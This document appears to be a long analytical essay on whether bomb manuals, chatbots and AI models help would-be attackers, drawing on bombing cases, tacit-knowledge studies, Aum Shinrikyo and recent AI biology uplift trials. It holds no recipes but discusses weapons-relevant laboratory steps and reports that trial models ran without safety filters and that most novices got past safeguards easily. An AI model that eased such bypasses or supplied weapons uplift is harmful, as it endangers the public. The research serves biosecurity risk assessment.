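The manuals that police often find in bombers' homes do not prove that manuals help people build bombs. If everyone who wants to build a bomb gets a manual, every successful bomber will own one, even if the manuals are useless. To measure the effect, we would need to know how often people with the same motive and ability succeed without a manual, and hardly any such people exist now that instructions are so easy to find.

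Failures are even harder to count. A successful bombing leads to a huge investigation, and researchers will read any diary the bomber kept. Someone who downloads a manual, finds it baffling and gives up leaves no trace. People whom the police arrest leave some record, but studies omit some of them. Mueller and Stewart left out plots that the authorities broke up too early to bring terrorism charges, and Gill and colleagues left out those that ended without a conviction. Studying only successful attacks will therefore overstate how much manuals help, and studying only arrests will understate it, because competent plotters are harder to catch.

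We also can't judge how well the manuals work by dividing the number of attackers by the number of readers. Most of the people behind those 390,000 visits were presumably curious, boastful, or employed to monitor the others. The tiny number of attacks that resulted is mainly evidence that few readers wanted to kill anyone. We can't infer from it how many of those who did want to kill were held back by a lack of skill.

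I would put most weight on two findings that hold up despite these problems. A small number of determined people have succeeded with written instructions and their own practice, so information can be enough. But plotters who tried to build something from instructions often failed, even when the instructions were easy to get, so most of them were probably not held back by a lack of information, or at least not the kind a manual contains.

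### What does a chatbot add?

Unlike a manual, a chatbot can answer a reader's questions, as the instructor of the 2011 course did. Stenersen thought the course's main attraction was that it helped people who did not know where to start. A chatbot can do that too, and it won't disappear after a month. It can also sort through contradictory documents, though it may make errors that a beginner would struggle to catch.

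Breivik's diary gives a rough idea of how much time this might save. If an AI had eliminated his two weeks of research, he would have finished perhaps a fifth sooner, because he would still have had two months of physical work. That would have been a convenience for him, but someone less patient might have given up during those two weeks. A good adviser might also have shortened the physical work by diagnosing mistakes, and it might have steered a man like Padilla from a fantasy to a workable plan, which requires no technical instructions.

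Human advisers have already tried coaching attackers from a distance. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) counted 14 American cases, involving 19 people, in which members of the Islamic State had given encouragement or direction over the internet. It called the practice a "game changer", though the results were poor. Seven of the cases were plots to attack targets in the United States, and the only people killed in those attacks were some of the attackers. In India, handlers coached a group for about 17 months and sent its members an instructional video, but the members failed when they tried to follow it and were arrested. A 2017 plot in Australia got further, and there the Islamic State had sent explosive material and bomb components as well as advice.

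These coaches and their pupils were often bad at what they were doing. An AI model that knows more might coach better, but it too would depend on what the pupil reported and could not make him careful. The record of these coaches and pupils therefore gives some support to Kenney's side of the argument, though it comes from a small number of unstable and careless people.

A chatbot might make more difference to whether plotters get caught. Three men in Ohio collected training videos in 2004 and 2005 but could not make sense of them alone, so they found a former special forces soldier to train them, and he was working for the FBI. Several of the Islamic State's American recruits also confided in informants. Plotters who ask a chatbot instead avoid informants, who are already looking for evidence, though the company that runs the chatbot may still find the conversation.

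### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 a pickup truck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a serving US Army special forces soldier, had shot himself just before, and seven people nearby suffered minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning, asking about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in a neighbouring state. The sheriff said this was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that the model's answers contained information already available on the internet and warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

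Both statements can be true, but neither shows that the chatbot made the driver much more capable. A search engine can answer a question about fireworks law. The driver also had years of military experience, so he is a poor example of a novice whom AI turned into a bomber. The police account shows that he found the chatbot useful enough to consult, but it doesn't identify anything he could not have done without it.

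The second case is more worrying because the bomb was far more powerful. In May 2025 a 25-year-old man blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI later charged a second man with supplying him with large amounts of explosive material. According to the FBI's complaint, the bomber used an AI chat program to research explosives a few days before the second man came to stay with him. The complaint says the two then ran experiments in the bomber's garage. The second man died in custody before trial, so no court has tested the allegations.

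If the complaint is right, the bomber had practiced, and he had information from a chatbot and materials from an accomplice. That would put him in much the same position as McVeigh, except that a chatbot replaced some of the reading. The chatbot may have saved him time or corrected a dangerous misunderstanding, but the public account does not show that it did either, and the chatbot could not have supplied the materials.

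Chat logs could eventually provide better evidence than manuals did. Investigators can't tell from a book on a shelf which pages its owner read or whether he understood them. A chat log shows them when he asked each question and what answer he received, which they can compare with what he bought and tested. If he failed, described the failure to the chatbot and succeeded the next day, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot helped. In both cases here, the authorities have described the subjects of the questions, but not what the attackers were able to do before and after asking them.

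## Why have written instructions often not been enough to build weapons?

When a bomb fails, investigators rarely learn whether its maker lacked a fact or a skill. Sociologists who study science can find out more easily why work failed, because scientists will usually show them round the laboratory and talk about what went wrong. They used such visits to develop an argument about weapons that predates Kenney's distinction between techne and mētis and still shapes the debate about AI and biology.

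Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His reasons were partly political. Dennis (2013) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi feared governments were taking control of science. If much of what scientists know is personal, no ministry can collect it and direct research from above. Although Polanyi wasn't writing about weapons, his reasoning implies that a spy who steals a laboratory's papers gets only part of what its scientists know.

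### A laser that nobody built from the papers

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins began visiting British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had invented it and announced this the year before. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reports that nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one. Even after a visit, their first attempts often failed.

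The interviews in this study suggest that part of the explanation is that some scientists deliberately held back information, though people often cite the study as proof that some skills can't be written down. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the information they needed. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and they made no new contacts when Collins told them who else was working on the laser.

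Other details were missing because nobody knew them. One scientist had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. One British laboratory could not machine a component as precisely as it thought necessary, but another had filed the same part roughly into shape and an American laboratory had used lengths of banister rail, both with complete success.

A good adviser could have solved some of these problems. Someone who knew about the banister rail could have saved the struggling laboratory perhaps six months with one sentence. But an adviser, human or AI, can't pass on what nobody has noticed, and the builder then has to rely on trial and error. Collins's study shows that the published papers were inadequate, but not how much of the missing knowledge was impossible to put into words.

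*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of a property of sapphire that Western scientists did not manage to repeat until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins blames at least some of the delay on a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Collins's idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They questioned the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. The physics is in textbooks and will survive. But if designers also need skills learned by working with experienced colleagues, those skills could die out if design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would then have to reinvent a good deal.

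Their first historical example is Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that putting a bomb together would be easy once the nuclear material was available. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had taken on extra work with plutonium, but largely because the physicists had underestimated the engineering.

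MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers said that their computer programs only approximated reality and that they needed judgement to know when to trust them. A newcomer took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried and failed to put everything he knew into a classified textbook. Many of the designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and wanted to show that computers could not replace testing. But the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

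Finally, countries that tried to copy a bomb struggled. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet Union still took four years to build its copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Dennis adds that Pakistan reportedly received blueprints and enough uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, but that this seems to have done little to speed up its programme.

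The Soviet case is weaker evidence because the country had to create a nuclear industry after a devastating war and spent much of the four years producing material. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better comparison because it had access to the national stock of material and to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests failed badly, but its designers had chosen to try something quite different from the Los Alamos weapons, so they were not simply following instructions. Pakistan had both the plans and the material, so it is the strongest evidence if the press reports are right.

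Unlike Livermore's early teams, all these countries had to solve the problem largely from scratch. The countries and Livermore all eventually succeeded, and Dennis therefore calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. Later programmes were also helped by knowing that the task was possible.

Another reason for caution is that nearly all the well-documented programmes wanted a reliable arsenal, much more than a single crude device. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi say they found nothing to rule out a crude weapon built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. For such people, getting the nuclear material might be the main obstacle.

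### What went wrong in biological weapons programmes

Biodefence specialist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014), she argues that such weapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely meet expectations, however much a government spends. Her close collaborator Kathleen Vogel also stresses the social side of weapons work in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). Neither researcher attributes every failure to tacit knowledge, so we can ask which problems an AI adviser could have solved.

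The most familiar problem is a lack of hands-on skill. According to a passage that *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) quotes from the book it reviews, scientists adapt a protocol to their own laboratory and seldom record the changes, so when the protocol goes to another laboratory, a researcher usually goes with it to demonstrate it. An AI model trained on written protocols could miss those changes too, unless somebody had described them elsewhere.

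Teams can also fail even when each member is competent. Specialists may have skills that don't fit together, or use technical terms that their colleagues don't understand. According to the research on organisations that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on, much of a group's knowledge lies in how its people, tasks and tools fit together. A programme that recruits one expert from a successful laboratory may therefore gain less than expected. An AI model could translate between specialists, but it would have more trouble replacing habits that a team has built up over years.

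Bad management also held back weapons programmes. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, shortages and political interference encouraged scientists to focus on following the "correct" procedure, and sometimes to fake results. The American programme was poorly coordinated, repeatedly reorganised and given low priority. Better protocols would not have solved these problems. They would not have helped much in Iraq and Libya either, where, according to research that Eden and colleagues cite, scientists on the nuclear programmes were so afraid of their dictators that they gave unrealistic estimates of their progress.

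Secrecy made matters worse. An earlier article, also called *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), argues that covert programmes restrict the spread of knowledge more tightly than open ones. People who can't discuss failures with colleagues may repeat the same mistakes. A private conversation with a chatbot could partly make up for this, although people in a secret programme might not trust the company that runs the chatbot.

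Building a weapon takes materials and equipment as well as knowledge. An adviser can tell people what they need, but they still have to get it, and their purchases may attract attention.

Despite these difficulties, the Soviet programme produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to a press report, based on a defector's account, that Eden and colleagues cite. A small group can't absorb the enormous waste of effort that a superpower could, which is why so many researchers have studied one Japanese cult.

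### A rich cult with scientists

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). The cult also tried to develop nuclear weapons, an effort that Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) examine in *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*. It failed completely in its attempt to develop a biological weapon that could kill on a large scale. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, points out that the cult had impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation, and infers that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people had claimed.

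The most detailed investigation is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). It draws on extensive interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, contrasted the cult's biological and chemical programmes when he presented the findings. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

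The chemical and biological programmes had the same leaders, source of money and need for secrecy. If those had been the only obstacles, the chemical weapon should have failed too. This suggests that the biological programme failed for lack of skill, or at least because of something particular to biology. But the two programmes used different scientists and needed different materials, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of skill. The chemical programme doesn't show that written instructions are enough either. Its chemists already had training, and even so the attack killed only 13 people on one of the busiest underground networks in the world.

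Aum is also a single case from the 1990s. It is good evidence that money and scientific literature didn't guarantee success then, but much weaker evidence about what a group could do with today's tools.

### Can people write the skill down, buy it or hire it?

Skills that once depended on a gifted individual often become routine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, manufacturers built much of the skill into machines, and now a laboratory buys one and trains its staff to use it. Scientists can also film a hand movement that is hard to describe. If they pay a specialist company to do the work instead, they don't need the skill themselves, though the company learns something about what they want.

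*Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (Revill and Jefferson, 2014) concludes that technological change, especially in communications, has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. It also rightly calls the concept "somewhat slippery", since people use it for tricks that nobody has bothered to write down (weak tacit knowledge), physical skills (somatic) and the shared habits of a team (communal). A video can capture an unwritten trick, but it can do very little to pass on a team's habits.

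Buying equipment has not always been enough either. Iraq's nuclear programme bought advanced machinery from Western companies, searched the literature thoroughly and obtained relevant software, but after some fifteen years it still had no bomb in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a shortage of skilled people as its greatest weakness. They also mention that an Israeli air raid had wrecked its reactor in 1981, so a lack of skill was not the only obstacle.

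Biology may be changing faster. Eden and colleagues ask whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusions will hold for newer gene-editing tools, which are quicker and easier to use. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* otherwise admires Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work but doubts that the barriers will survive further progress.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), published by the research organisation RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments are wrong to assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They cite Breivik, who carried out difficult chemistry for his bomb without a teacher. They also cite past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. They think these efforts suggest that people can put the important steps into words.

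From this, Brent and McKelvey draw up a list of "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures, which a language model can describe. They then tried three models from 2024 and found that the models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus in the laboratory. If they are right, the much stronger models of 2026 should do at least as well. Brent and McKelvey call for better tests, but say it may already be too late for these to make much difference.

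Breivik is a weaker example than he first appears, because his two months of physical work gave him time to acquire skill by practising. He was also doing chemistry, which Danzig thinks is well suited to recipes. But if a determined beginner can gain the necessary skill alone, he doesn't need a teacher, and the barrier only delays him. Part of the dispute is therefore about words, because both sides could be right about the same person. Brent and McKelvey deny that attackers need knowledge that nobody can express, while Dennis says that attackers without experience will be slower and fail more often.

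More seriously, the test of the AI models didn't show whether a beginner could carry out their guidance. Hooker, of the AI company Cohere, and co-authors from several other institutions reviewed the research on AI and biological risk and found it immature and often speculative. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is out of date because the models have improved a lot since then, but accurate text still doesn't prove that a beginner can do the work.

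Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence on management and secrecy applies best to organisations that want large, dependable weapons, and less well to one person who would settle for something small and unreliable. A lone attacker has no rival departments to coordinate and no frightened subordinates who fake results. But he also has nobody to share the work with, and he must still find materials without being noticed.

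### What each side should expect from a trial

Researchers have begun to test these arguments with controlled trials. In a simple version, beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks using the internet, and a randomly chosen half can also use an AI model.

If the missing skill is hard to put into words, people using AI should understand the procedure better and write better plans, but fail at much the same practical steps as everyone else. A human instructor standing beside them should help more than the model does. If Brent and McKelvey are right that words are enough, people with good guidance should complete the work. If AI is the better guide, its users' advantage should be clearest after something goes wrong, when they can ask for a diagnosis. Dennis's view suggests that the AI group would succeed faster, after fewer failed attempts. In that case, researchers who ended a trial after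 a few weeks could mistake slow learners for people who would never have learned.

The trial could also support Brent and McKelvey on tacit knowledge without showing that AI matters, as the last row of this table illustrates.

| Internet only | Internet and AI | Is tacit knowledge a barrier? | Information uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most fail | Most fail | Probably, unless the trial was too short or the AI gave poor advice | Little |
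| Most fail | Most succeed | Less than people thought, since good advice was enough | Large |
| Most succeed | Most succeed | Not for these tasks | Little |

In practice the researchers would also provide the laboratory, the materials and permission to use them. Participants could ask for supplies openly and fail without attracting police attention. Even a large uplift would therefore apply only to the hands-on work. An attacker would still have to obtain supplies and keep the work secret, which caused problems for Aum and the state programmes.

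## Do AI models help novices do laboratory biology?

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran a trial to test whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help novices do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. The group recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. They worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and were paid by the hour.

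The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure out tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure genetic material, and the middle three tasks formed the core sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and nobody showed them how the equipment worked. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

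One study randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
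|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. It looked more useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. If AI had no effect, a lead that large in the success rate would still occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The lead was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less trustworthy because people may have dropped out for reasons connected with how their work was going.

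AI users also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step except the final step of the DNA task. With more time, more AI users might have finished the tasks, as Dennis's "show slower" view of tacit knowledge would predict.

More than half of the internet group, who had no AI, succeeded at growing cells without a teacher. This is surprising because biologists usually learn sterile technique, and how to judge the health of cells by eye, from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if novices needed to see the techniques performed.

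### How much can nine finishers tell us?

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so luck could easily have changed the result. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

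The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%. The best guess is that AI helps modestly, but a slight hindrance or a large benefit remains possible. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

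The trial is more informative about the absolute success rate. Only four of the 77 people with AI finished, so the true rate for novices like these is very unlikely to be anywhere near the 27% that outside forecasters expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, collected forecasts of the result from 77 people: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% without AI and 40% with it, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their own work was to learn.

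Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once the forecasters knew the result. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%, roughly double their original estimate. They evidently thought laboratory skill was one obstacle among several, since a fivefold rise in the success rate raised their estimate of the danger much less than fivefold.

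### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The low completion rate is weaker evidence for the tacit-knowledge side of the argument than it seems, because the AI often gave bad advice. According to Hong and colleagues, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. AI users placed their first orders sooner than the others but were no more likely to order correctly.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reconstructs what went wrong from the AI users' conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before doing any bench work in the DNA task, participants had to choose the right starting materials and a suitable way of combining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 AI users who ordered materials used the wrong ones and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded. Most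 had seemed to fail at the bench because the original analysis found that 56 of the 60 had ordered the right materials, yet only 12 finished the task. But many had ordered several things and then used the wrong ones.

Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate that the original figures implied. If all 60 had started correctly and done equally well at the bench, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Even among those 29, 17 failed. Poor advice and lack of practical skill both seem to have held people back, and AI companies can fix poor advice much more easily. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the 2025 models had performed much worse on badly written questions.

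The laboratory scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). Drawing on about 60 years of combined experience, they argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak safeguard. They may be right, but the virologists' forecasts are a reason to be careful with experts' opinions of what beginners can do.

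### On a computer, novices gained far more

Earlier studies had mostly examined planning and looking things up. In 2023, Soice and colleagues had students without scientific training ask chatbots about pandemic viruses, and reported that the chatbots gave them worrying help. In 2024, a RAND trial found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with AI and plans written with the internet alone. OpenAI ran a trial the same year with 50 biology experts and 50 students. With AI, accuracy on a ten-point scale rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. These studies all tested models that are now long out of date.

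*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found a large effect. Novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The problems came from eight sets of tasks, and the AI models were from around the same time as Active Site's. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The paper reports novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but those figures compare odds, not percentages.

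The groups were small. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, switching between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with AI or without. The switching in the first group helps cancel out differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general, especially as some of the study's participants had tested AI models before.

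Novices using AI outscored experts working without it on three of the four sets of tasks that compared them. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably favors the novices. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices using AI scored 25.3%.

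AI did not help with one long virology exercise, in which people scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's advantage elsewhere may have come from finding the right information, and a good librarian could have provided some of the same help. But the exercise had other problems, including incomplete instructions and some refusals by the models.

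AI companies' safeguards made little difference to these novices. About 90% of those with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past them. The novices used models from 2025, and several companies have since strengthened their safeguards.

### Why do good answers not become good experiments?

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a few months later, people with access to o3 and other leading models struggled to finish a sequence of basic laboratory tasks.

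Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, so each question already describes the problem in the right technical language, whereas novices in the lab have to describe it themselves. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture could have shown a model details that a beginner would not think to mention. The participants who used AI the most did no better at growing cells than those who used it the least.

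Novices are also bad at spotting wrong answers. When the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer on a test loses one mark, but in a laboratory it can ruin every later step. These errors add up quickly, and although most people in Active Site's internet group could grow cells, only one in fifteen finished all three core tasks.

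In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), OpenAI introduces 100 routine tasks because existing tests, which use images chosen for scientific papers, may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Many older tests have also become too easy. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about models' abilities, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

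Laboratory trials can instead underestimate what AI can do. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, warns in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that the trial may have done so because many participants were slow to learn how to use AI. Real offenders might have longer than the trial's eight weeks, or use software that someone else has built around a model. But they would also have to find a laboratory and obtain the materials, both of which Active Site provided.

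### Have newer models changed the result?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The original cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find that 7% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, rising to 11% by 2030. They did not know how many of the 2025 failures began with bad advice, which Rodriguez and colleagues have since shown, so their estimates now look low.

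The only newer uplift trials with published results come from AI companies, which summarise them in the "system cards" they release with their models. Participants in these trials write plans instead of doing experiments, and many are already trained biologists, so the trials can't replace Active Site's. In one, Anthropic asked people with PhD-level training to write a virology protocol using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it made available to selected organisations in April 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, their protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

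The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 is hard to interpret. If a single critical failure is enough to ruin an experiment, removing two may not help until the last one is also removed. The averages also don't fall steadily with each new model, since users of Claude Opus 4.5, which came before 4.6, averaged 5.6. On the virology test that Zhang and colleagues also used, Mythos Preview scored 57.4% by itself, about twice what their novices scored with 2025 models.

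*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a November 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models. Participants had 16 hours to complete a project on either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Thirteen of the 16 people on the virus project and 14 of the 16 on the metals project said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered.

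Guesses about how people would have done without AI are much weaker evidence than a comparison group. Active Site's trial shows that such opinions can be wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI came to think it was helping less.

Even so, Anthropic no longer relies on its models being unhelpful. After many tests, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model, as a precaution, as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, and the company added safeguards. It does not treat the model as able to help make new kinds, because the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the level of new kinds of weapon, but doubts that this sort of exercise would reveal in advance when a model had.

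### Laboratories that AI can run

So far the AI has only advised while a person did the bench work, but automation could change that. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do computer-based biological design work by themselves, which used to require specialist software skills. This is execution uplift, even though people still do the experiments. GovAI adds that experts may also benefit, because agents let them try many more designs.

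Some laboratories have automated part of the physical work too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the instruments. In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored a message in DNA and read it back, and the person making the request did not need to know how to do either.

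Scientists still built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it, dealt with equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. Turner points out that the project did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work. Other robotic laboratories also depend on people. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes machines that work around the clock while students fix problems remotely.

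An agent in charge of a laboratory also has to decide what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics projects. It gave agents the records available at the time and compared their choices with what the scientists had done. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Giving such a hint takes expertise that novices usually lack, so for now an automated laboratory probably helps experts more than novices.

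If agents get better at such decisions, automation could remove the obstacle that stopped most of Active Site's participants, because a novice would need access to the machines but not steady hands or a trained eye. The owners of automated laboratories would then be important gatekeepers, since they could ask customers what their experiments are for.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

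There is far less public evidence about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons than about biological ones. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 has a section on all four kinds, but the threats it considers in detail and nearly all the tests it reports are biological. Signature Science (2026), an American contractor, says it designs laboratory tests of chemical as well as biological uplift. There seems to be no public controlled trial of AI's effect on chemical laboratory work, or on work with radiological or nuclear weapons. Governments may have secret results.

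The biology results do not easily apply to other fields, where the limiting step may be different. The lack of evidence is most worrying in chemistry. If Danzig is right that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, good advice might help more in chemistry than in biology, at least for people with some training. However, Aum Shinrikyo's trained chemists still had limited success.

Getting the materials is probably the main obstacle to making radiological and nuclear weapons. Better design advice would mostly help people who already had the material, and hardly anyone outside governments has the material for a nuclear weapon. A test limited to questions about nuclear physics could therefore show a large improvement in a model's answers that had almost no effect on the number of weapons. It would be more useful to know whether AI helps people obtain controlled materials without attracting attention,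 but no public trial has tested this.

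## Was skill still a barrier to cybercrime, and has AI lowered it?

A skilled hacker can write what he knows into a program and sell copies of it, whereas a skilled biologist can't sell a novice his manual skill. Criminals were selling such programs long before chatbots existed, so people who knew very little about computers could already commit many kinds of cybercrime.

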